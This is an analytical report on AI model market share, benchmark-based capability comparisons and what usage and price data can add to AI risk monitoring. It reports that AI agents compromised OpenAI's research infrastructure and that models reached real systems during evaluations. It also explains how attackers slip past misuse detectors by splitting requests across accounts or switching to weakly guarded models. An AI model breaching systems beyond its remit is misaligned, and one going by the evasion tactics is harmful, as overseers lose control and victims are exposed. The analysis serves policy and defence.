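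Correcting for price doesn't settle which model buyers value more. In the week to December 7, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 7.9 times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5.5 (a natural log ratio of 2.07). If Opus costs $5 more per million tokens, the simple demand model puts DeepSeek 1.57 units of quality ahead with a price coefficient of 0.1, but Opus 0.43 units ahead with a coefficient of 0.5. Published estimates of how strongly customers respond to price are compatible with both coefficients.

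### Did the capability gap reverse too?

A year earlier, the same kind of data seemed to show that closed models were secure. They had about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in Nagle and Yue's study of mid-2025. Tunguz (2025), an investor who writes about the software industry, described open models' share as stable at 22% to 25%, apart from a brief spike to 35%.

The change came quickly in the spring of 2026. Chinese models had only 6% to 13% of usage in February, according to figures that Chu attributes to the broadcaster CNBC. By the end of April, closed models' share of tokens had fallen to 51.6% in Borri and colleagues' data, and the first of the 30 weeks of Chinese leadership ended on May 3. In June, Tunguz put open-weight models at 69.1% of the tokens he could classify. (Some open-weight models are American, so the open-weight and Chinese shares are not the same.)

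If market share followed relative capability, Chinese models should have caught up with American ones at around the same time. The best check comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Models tested | Capability | Cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models, 2025 | Behind American models | Behind American models | Behind American models, but use of Chinese models was rising rapidly |
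| Kimi K2 Thinking, late 2025 | Behind the leading American models, ahead of earlier open-weight ones | — | A tenth as many downloads after a month as DeepSeek R1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 8 months behind | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks | — |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Far behind in cyberattack skills, the only area tested | — | — |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement of the 2025 results, reported that DeepSeek trailed on all three counts. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek no longer trailed on cost but still trailed on capability, although V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. The timing suggests that lower costs contributed more to the reversal in market share than a narrowing capability gap did.

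V4 Pro's most prominent list price did not show its cost advantage. New input cost $1.74 per million tokens, more than twice the $0.75 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. But V4 Pro's output was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini's, and its stored input cost about a fifth as much. CAISI compared the full cost of tasks that both models solved on seven benchmarks, and V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because no other American model was close to V4 Pro in both price and performance on public benchmarks.

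The size of the capability gap depended heavily on the tests used. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by only 96% to 90% on GPQA Diamond and by 100% to 97% on a mathematics test. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in a different programming language, GPT-5.5 led by 78% to 44%.

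CAISI combined its results into a capability scale on which a lead of 200 points means three times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so on a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI is an American government agency with an interest in such comparisons, but it committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly.

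By the time Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Chinese models had led in token usage for more than two months. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. Kimi never took full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On Artificial Analysis's general index in September, Kimi K3 was less than ten points behind the leader, so a model can be modestly behind in general capability and very far behind in a particular skill.

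The evidence since then doesn't suggest that the gap has closed. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be up to nine months. He blamed American export controls, China's chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

Followers can win market share without closing the gap if both sides keep improving. A developer that stays eight months behind offers in April 2026 roughly what the leader offered in August 2025. Many tasks don't get harder, so the cheaper model can do more and more of them. One group of developers told Yicai Global that Chinese models could already do most of the work in ordinary applications, and that only complex tasks justified paying tens of times as much. On this account, the reversal on OpenRouter shows that the followers became good enough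 for a lot of routine work.

Downloads, the other common measure of adoption, also didn't match the test results. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking was better than earlier open-weight models, but after a month it had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had had, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

### Tests closer to paid work

One could try to settle the disagreement with tests that resemble the work customers pay for. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as design and data work, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

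The table compares these results with an index, prices and usage. The comparison is rough because some of the figures are for the previous version of the same model.

| Measure | Claude Fable | Claude Opus | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, November 2026 | 41.3% (version 5.2) | about 21% (version 5.5) | about 21% |
| Artificial Analysis index, September 2026 | 53.4 (version 5.1) | 50.7 (version 5) | 52.8 |
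| List price per million input tokens | about $10 (version 5.1) | about $5 (version 5) | $10 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, week to December 7 | Under 3.7 trillion (any version) | 9.8 trillion (version 5.5) | Under 3.7 trillion |

Token counts are the worst guide to capability. Opus ranks first by tokens, although Fable did about twice as well on the freelance projects. Spending seems to be misleading in the same way. Willison quotes figures from Ramp, which issues business credit cards, on what its customers spent on Anthropic's models in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 received 28.0% of the money, and Fable came third, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 8.3%. Willison thinks Fable's cost made it less popular. Many customers apparently knew about the more capable model and decided they didn't need it, or couldn't afford it.

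Price puts Fable in joint first place but also makes Astra look twice as valuable as Opus, when the two did equally well. The index matches the project results best, because it puts Fable first and the other two close together, but it greatly understates Fable's lead. Fable scored 0.6 points higher than Astra on the index, where both scored over 50, yet Fable completed about twice as many projects as Astra. Some of that difference may come from improvements between Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

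Three models are far too few for a firm conclusion, since a measure that ranked them at random would put Fable first one time in three. All three are American, so these results can't show how much freelance work the leading Chinese models could do.

A second realistic test, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) from the coding company Cognition, grades software changes by whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. This adds only a little support for Fable's first place, because both comparisons come from Anthropic, which sells Fable.

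Realistic tests are expensive, so they cover few models. Of the 782 models on Zhu's capability scale, only twelve had a result on the Remote Labor Index and eleven had one on GDPval, both built from economically valuable tasks. The scale therefore depends almost entirely on conventional benchmarks.

### Why the order can be right when the distances are wrong

Zhu examined how reliable such a scale is. Ten of its 64 benchmarks serve as anchors, which connect old models with new ones, so a fault in an anchor can distort the whole scale. Each anchor has at least ten scores from before July 2024 and at least ten from after, and still distinguishes between recent models. Developers reported 40% of the scores on the anchors, compared with 19% of those on the other benchmarks.

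If an anchor's questions had leaked into training data, models that could have seen them should score higher than their general capability predicts. Zhu planned to look for this by comparing models from before and after each anchor's publication, but seven of the ten anchors were older than almost every model in the data, which left too few earlier models to compare. A second test checked whether equally capable models released in different years scored alike on each anchor. Six of the nine anchors with enough data failed. Leaked questions would explain the failures, but so might other differences between models from different years.

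When Zhu rebuilt the scale without those six anchors, the order of the models hardly changed. The rank correlation between the old and new scales was 0.998, where 1 means an identical order. But the estimated yearly fall in the log price of a given capability shrank from 0.89 to 0.38. These two figures treat each capability estimate as exact. Under Zhu's planned method, the change was smaller (from 0.51 to 0.34) and could be due to chance.

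For example, suppose a market has one cheap and one expensive model, and a year later new models replace them at the same prices.

| Model | Price | Capability on scale 1 | Capability on scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cheap model | $1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| New cheap model | $1.00 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Old expensive model | $2.72 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| New expensive model | $2.72 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The four models rank in the same order on both scales, and on both the new models are 0.9 units better than the ones they replace. But customers pay 2.72 times as much for a model that is one unit better on scale 1 or two units better on scale 2. The price of a given capability therefore falls by 59% on scale 1 but by only 36% on scale 2.

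Similarly, in the real data, the average improvement in the models on sale was about the same with and without the six anchors, but the typical gradient of log price against capability fell from 1.00 to 0.48.

The danger is even greater for capability gaps. The old expensive model leads the new cheap one by 0.1 units on scale 1 and by 1.1 on scale 2, eleven times as much, and a perfect rank correlation would not reveal the difference. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag depends only on the order of the models, so it would stay the same however its scale was stretched, as long as V4 Pro really belongs next to GPT-5.

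Even with a correlation of 0.998, models of similar capability can be ranked in the wrong order. Among 496 models, a typical model could still move about nine places up or down. The order of a strong model and a weak one is reliable, but the order of the top five may not be. However, Zhu's audit found that capability estimates were more precise for the best models, because more people test them. The typical error in the top fifth of models was less than half that in the bottom fifth.

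Benchmarks can even rank models in the wrong order when the choice of tests favours one developer. DeepSeek's benchmarks put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6, but CAISI's scale put it 199 points lower. Dropping suspect benchmarks from a public collection, as Zhu did, can't reveal this error if the remaining tests share the bias. Detecting it requires new tests that developers have not seen.

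## What can usage and price data add to risk monitoring?

Buyers want the model that does their work best, but government safety institutes, regulators and developers' security teams want to know whether people will use a model to cause serious harm, or whether the model might cause harm by itself. To judge this, they need to know what the model can do, who has access to it, and what people do with it. Market data are poor evidence of capability but better evidence of access and use.

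### Capability, access and use

A rough formula shows how the three combine:

expected harmful successes = people with access × share who try × chance of success

Suppose a model can break into company networks, and its developer gives it only to vetted organisations with 10,000 staff between them. If one person in 100,000 would misuse it, and half of those who try would succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.05. If the developer then sells the same model to 10 million customers, at the same rates of misuse and success, the expected number rises to 50, a thousand times higher, although the model's capability hasn't changed. Safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten would reduce it to 5.

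Market data help mainly with estimating how many people have access to a model, and a little with estimating the share who try to misuse it. Estimating their chance of success requires testing the model. The formula leaves out how bad each success would be and any harm a model causes without a malicious user.

| Question | Best evidence | What market data add |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Tests with safeguards off | Very little, though an unusual price may suggest which models to test |
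| Who can reach it? | Access rules and licences | Customer numbers, countries, hosts and prices |
| What do people do with it? | Developers' own records and victims' reports | Types of task, and movement between models |

### A dangerous ability with no sales record

A recent test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why we can't infer capability from sales figures. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, working without human help, compromised the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

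AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the result measures the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public can get them to do. The simulation also had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A well-defended company would be a harder target.

Market data could not have revealed this ability, partly because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before it went on sale. GPT-6 Astra is an even clearer case. By August 7, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that the model might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework, but it was still describing Astra as an upcoming model, so there were no customers. Claude Mythos Preview was also nearly absent from market data because Anthropic gave it only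 to selected organisations.

An unreleased model can also do harm, and it doesn't need paying customers to do so. In July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer.

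After a model is released, safeguards can keep an ability from showing up in its usage data. If the public version refuses to attack networks, its usage records will contain few successful attacks, however good it would be at them. Refusals show that some people asked for attacks, but not whether the attacks would have succeeded without the safeguards. Anyone who gets around the safeguards gains the ability immediately, even if months of usage data showed no sign of it.

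Even successful misuse can be too small to notice in usage and price data. The median successful run in AISI's test cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A hundred such runs would cost $16,800, about 0.6% of what OpenRouter's customers spent on Anthropic's models in one week of September 2025.

### Why rare misuse is hard to find

Developers can inspect their own traffic, but the rarity of dangerous requests causes problems there too. A service might receive 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. If its automatic detector caught 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would raise 90 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones each day, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

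The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = r × c ÷ [r × c + (1 − r) × f]

Here r is the share of requests that are dangerous (one in a million), c is the share of dangerous requests that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Because r is so small, f matters far more than c. Catching every dangerous request would add only ten true alarms a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would remove 90,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector would have to flag fewer than one harmless request in a million.

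People can't check that many alarms by hand. At two minutes each, 100,000 alarms would take more than 400 people working eight-hour days.

Grouping alarms by account can make dangerous requests much easier to spot. Suppose the requests come from a million accounts that each send 100 a day. A harmless account sets off a false alarm about once every ten days. If all the dangerous requests come from one account, it sets off about 90 alarms in a day. Investigating every account with at least five alarms in a day would pick out a harmless one only about once every two weeks across all million accounts.

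That calculation assumes false alarms occur at random. In practice, a consultant who legally tests clients' security might set off the detector every day. An attacker who knows the rule can also spread 100 requests over 100 accounts.

Outsiders who see only a model's total usage cannot find such an attacker. If dangerous requests tripled from 100 to 300 a day, the total would rise by 0.0002%, which is far smaller than the ordinary weekly swings on OpenRouter.

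### Reach and cost

Market data are more useful once a test has identified a dangerous ability, because they can show how far it is spreading. The developer of a closed model with that ability can suspend suspicious accounts or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model. A monitor could then track how many companies host the open-weight model, in which countries, and at what price. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, but a rise from zero to several hundred thousand in a week would still show that the ability had spread too far to contain.

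The gap in months between frontier and open-weight models is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. AISI's 2025 tests found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber skills, and its later tests found a smaller lag. AISI warns that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

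The gap also varies between skills, as Kimi K3's results showed. Lawfare cites a similar finding for the earlier Kimi 2.5, which was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. A single estimate of the lag in "cyber capability" would understate it for some kinds of attack and overstate it for others.

Prices can show how many attempts an attacker can afford. The median successful run in AISI's test took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At those prices, $10,000 would pay for about 23 runs with the older model and 59 with the newer one. The cost of reaching a fixed score on ordinary benchmarks has recently fallen about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a $168 run would cost about $13 a year later, but we don't know whether the cost of dangerous abilities is falling as fast.

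Such a price series would need a capability test at every step. A cheap model that fails the test should be excluded, because an attack that never works has no meaningful price. The figures also leave out the attacker's time and skill, and the cost of getting around safeguards.

### Attackers with cheap models

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provides some evidence of what attackers use. In November 2026, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) warned of a rise in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers had combined automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a model without the right to do so.

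The rise does not seem to reflect a new level of capability. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports NCSC's statement that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Monitoring only the most capable models would have missed some of the attackers. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that these attackers were using older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

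Market data showed that cheap models had become widely available before this rise in attacks, but not that anyone was misusing them. Cheap Chinese models took the lead on OpenRouter in the spring of 2026, and NCSC dates the rise in attacks from September. The timing is consistent with cheap models having made attacks affordable. But ordinary developers were also moving to those models to save money, and OpenRouter's totals would have looked much the same if no attacker had joined them.

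A reseller's traffic appears in the developer's records, but the account may belong to an innocent customer or list a false country. An attacker who runs an open model on a private machine leaves no trace in any seller's data.

Movement towards models with weaker safeguards could be a better signal if monitors compared types of work. Suppose a developer tightens its cyber safeguards, and over the next month security-related requests to a weakly protected rival rise from 1.0 million to 1.5 million a day, while the rival's other requests rise by 10%. Without the new safeguards, security requests would likely have risen to about 1.1 million, so the safeguards probably explain the other 0.4 million. Many of those requests will come from honest security staff whom the safeguards had blocked, so investigators would still have to find out who sent them.

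Developers publish some direct evidence of misuse, such as Anthropic's reports on how attackers have used Claude. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that the use of Claude to write deceptive emails fell by 8.6% in Anthropic's data, and suggests that attackers had moved on to more serious uses. It also points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models. Skilled attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched, so reported misuse could fall because attackers have switched.

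Two other markets might fill part of that gap. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground sellers of AI hacking services and jailbroken models. A falling price there could mean that safeguards were getting easier to break, although a police operation that drove away customers could also lower prices. Demand for emergency help after attacks is another possible signal. Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026) reports that some security firms say AI has brought them more work than they can handle, while others disagree. Victims have good reason to pay for this help, but they often don't know whether their attacker used AI.

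Record numbers of software patches had appeared by late September, but Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in attacks. Reports of misuse can therefore confirm that a risk has materialised, but anyone who waits for them before acting will act late.

### Use inside the laboratories

AI developers use their own models before customers do, and often much more heavily. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 95% of active users inside the company use plugins each week, compared with 21% at the most advanced customer firms and 9% at typical ones. Plugins connect an AI agent to other tools and data. Customer data therefore lag behind usage at the developers themselves.

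Internal use is especially important for monitoring the risk from recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI systems doing much of the research that produces better AI systems. Capabilities could then improve faster than people learn to control them. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, valued at the prices customers pay. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), puts the median at $2,400 a day in October, a fourfold rise in about two months. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top researchers' use at up to $23,000 a day.

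The follow-up also estimates how often agents finished research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

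The success rates are much better evidence of automation than the spending figures. The median researcher's $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. An outside firm that paid that much would show that it valued the product highly. OpenAI pays itself, so its real cost is the computing power and whatever else it could have done with the chips. Researchers who don't see a bill may also run agents on tasks of little value.

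Spending has grown outside research too. By June 2026, median use of agents at OpenAI was 56 times its November 2025 level in the research department, 32 times in customer support and 13 times in the legal department. The last two departments don't build AI models, so much of the growth in research must reflect a general move to agents.

Running time is also easy to misread. In August, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The Fortune article Kahn (2026), *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, summarizes this as agents doing three days' work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure counts hours of running time, including those of many agents running at once. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full workday to the total.

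Success rates depend on which tasks researchers give agents. Suppose agents complete 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers assign equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 50%. If the agents improve to 90% and 30%, but researchers now make four fifths of the tasks hard, the overall rate falls to 42% even though the agents are better at both kinds of task. The rate could also rise without the agents improving, if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail. OpenAI's time bands reduce this problem, but tasks within a band still differ in difficulty.

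In the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Automating half the work does not double the pace of research either. If agents do half of a project ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what its agents produced.

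Total usage can also hide a change that matters for safety. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra for one kind of training fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A regulator would need the figures for each model, because someone who saw only the total would hardly have noticed the restriction.

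### Studying use without reading conversations

Developers hold the best records of what people do with their models, but the records contain medical questions, business plans and private quarrels. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, summarizes users' conversations without showing them to staff. A Claude model extracts the topic and other features of each conversation. A program then groups similar conversations, and Claude writes a short description of each group that leaves out private details. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or users, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that might identify a person.

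In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the pattern of topics with about 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the same structure appeared across many accounts.

Anthropic uses Clio for its Economic Index, which matches conversations to a US government list of job tasks. The first edition, in February 2025, analysed about four million conversations and classed 37% of them as computing and mathematical work, mostly software. An index like this could show usage shifting towards a sensitive field, such as laboratory biology, but most of that usage would be legitimate.

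OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) also relied on automatic classifiers, so no researcher read users' messages. It found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. The study matched some users to data on their jobs in a secure system that protected privacy by releasing results only for groups of at least 100 people. It also excluded banned accounts. This was sensible for a study of ordinary life, but it removed many of the people a risk monitor would want to know about.

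These methods protect privacy by hiding small groups of requests, and dangerous misuse usually falls into such groups. If one request in a million is dangerous, a random sample of a million requests will contain one on average, and about 37% of such samples will contain none. Clio found the spammers because they sent similar requests in bulk. If a careful attacker asked twenty unusual questions, the system would discard them as too small a group.

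### Legal thresholds and reporting

European law already treats reach as part of risk. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that trigger these duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level after considering the criteria in Annex XIII.

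Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the number of registered users among its criteria, along with training data, computing power and benchmark results. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption doesn't automatically make the model a systemic risk, because the Commission still has to weigh it with the other criteria.

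The rule counts businesses rather than tokens, so a few customers whose agents use many tokens can't push a model over the threshold. But it works better for closed models than for open ones. A European firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately doesn't have to register with anyone. A business that uses a model through a marketplace might be registered there and not with the developer. The count also doesn't measure how dangerous each use is, since 10,000 translation agencies count the same as 10,000 chemical companies.

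Another European law, the Digital Services Act, requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months. Those with more than 45 million face stricter duties. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, which shows that developers can produce such figures when the law requires them.

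Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) proposed that governments combine three kinds of information: which products contain a model, how people use those products, and what incidents follow. Together, these would be more useful than any one alone. If reported incidents double, each use may have become twice as risky, or twice as many people may be using the model. Regulators can tell which only if they know how much the model is used, just as road safety officials need to know how far people drive as well as how many crash.

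Fewer rules cover use inside laboratories. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It doesn't require them to report how much of their research is done by AI. OpenAI argues that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track progress towards recursive self-improvement. A legal duty would matter most if the figures became embarrassing or commercially valuable, because a company that publishes voluntarily can stop.

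### Privacy, secrecy and gaming

Many people would object to a government that watches how they use AI. Even totals can expose someone, for example if a report shows that one user in a small town asked about a rare disease. Regulators can partly address these concerns by collecting only counts for large groups and adding random errors to them. An error of 50 barely changes a count of four million translation requests, but it makes a count of 12 suspicious requests useless. Regulators could therefore use this data to follow broad trends, but not to find individual attackers.

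Serious cases therefore need a separate reporting route, with legal limits on what a developer may hand over and when. Banks already report suspicious transactions to the authorities, but the volume of reports is a reason for caution. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million in 2023. A developer that faces penalties for not reporting will report too much, and the 100,000 false alarms will go to investigators instead of the developer.

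Companies have their own reasons to keep detailed internal figures secret. Rivals could use them to see which research projects a laboratory was backing, and investors could trade on them. A regulator could accept the figures in confidence and publish them late or in broad ranges. This is a reasonable way to protect commercial secrets, but it depends on trust, and a developer might worry that a government that is also its customer would use the data in a contract dispute.

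Companies also have a reason to manipulate any figure that has legal consequences. A developer close to a legal threshold of 10,000 business users could sell through a partner, so that customers register with the partner instead. A laboratory could avoid reporting automated research by recording its agents' work as product testing. Auditors can make this harder by comparing reported usage with bills, staff interviews and records of computing power. They would catch a false total more easily than a misleading category, because spending on chips leaves payment records, while classifying a task requires judgment.

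Monitoring can give defenders time to repair their systems even when attackers avoid it by running open models on their own machines, because those attackers have to give up the best models for as long as open ones trail them. This evasion is still a serious problem, and closer monitoring would encourage it. Monitoring also achieves less as the lag between open models and the best ones shrinks.
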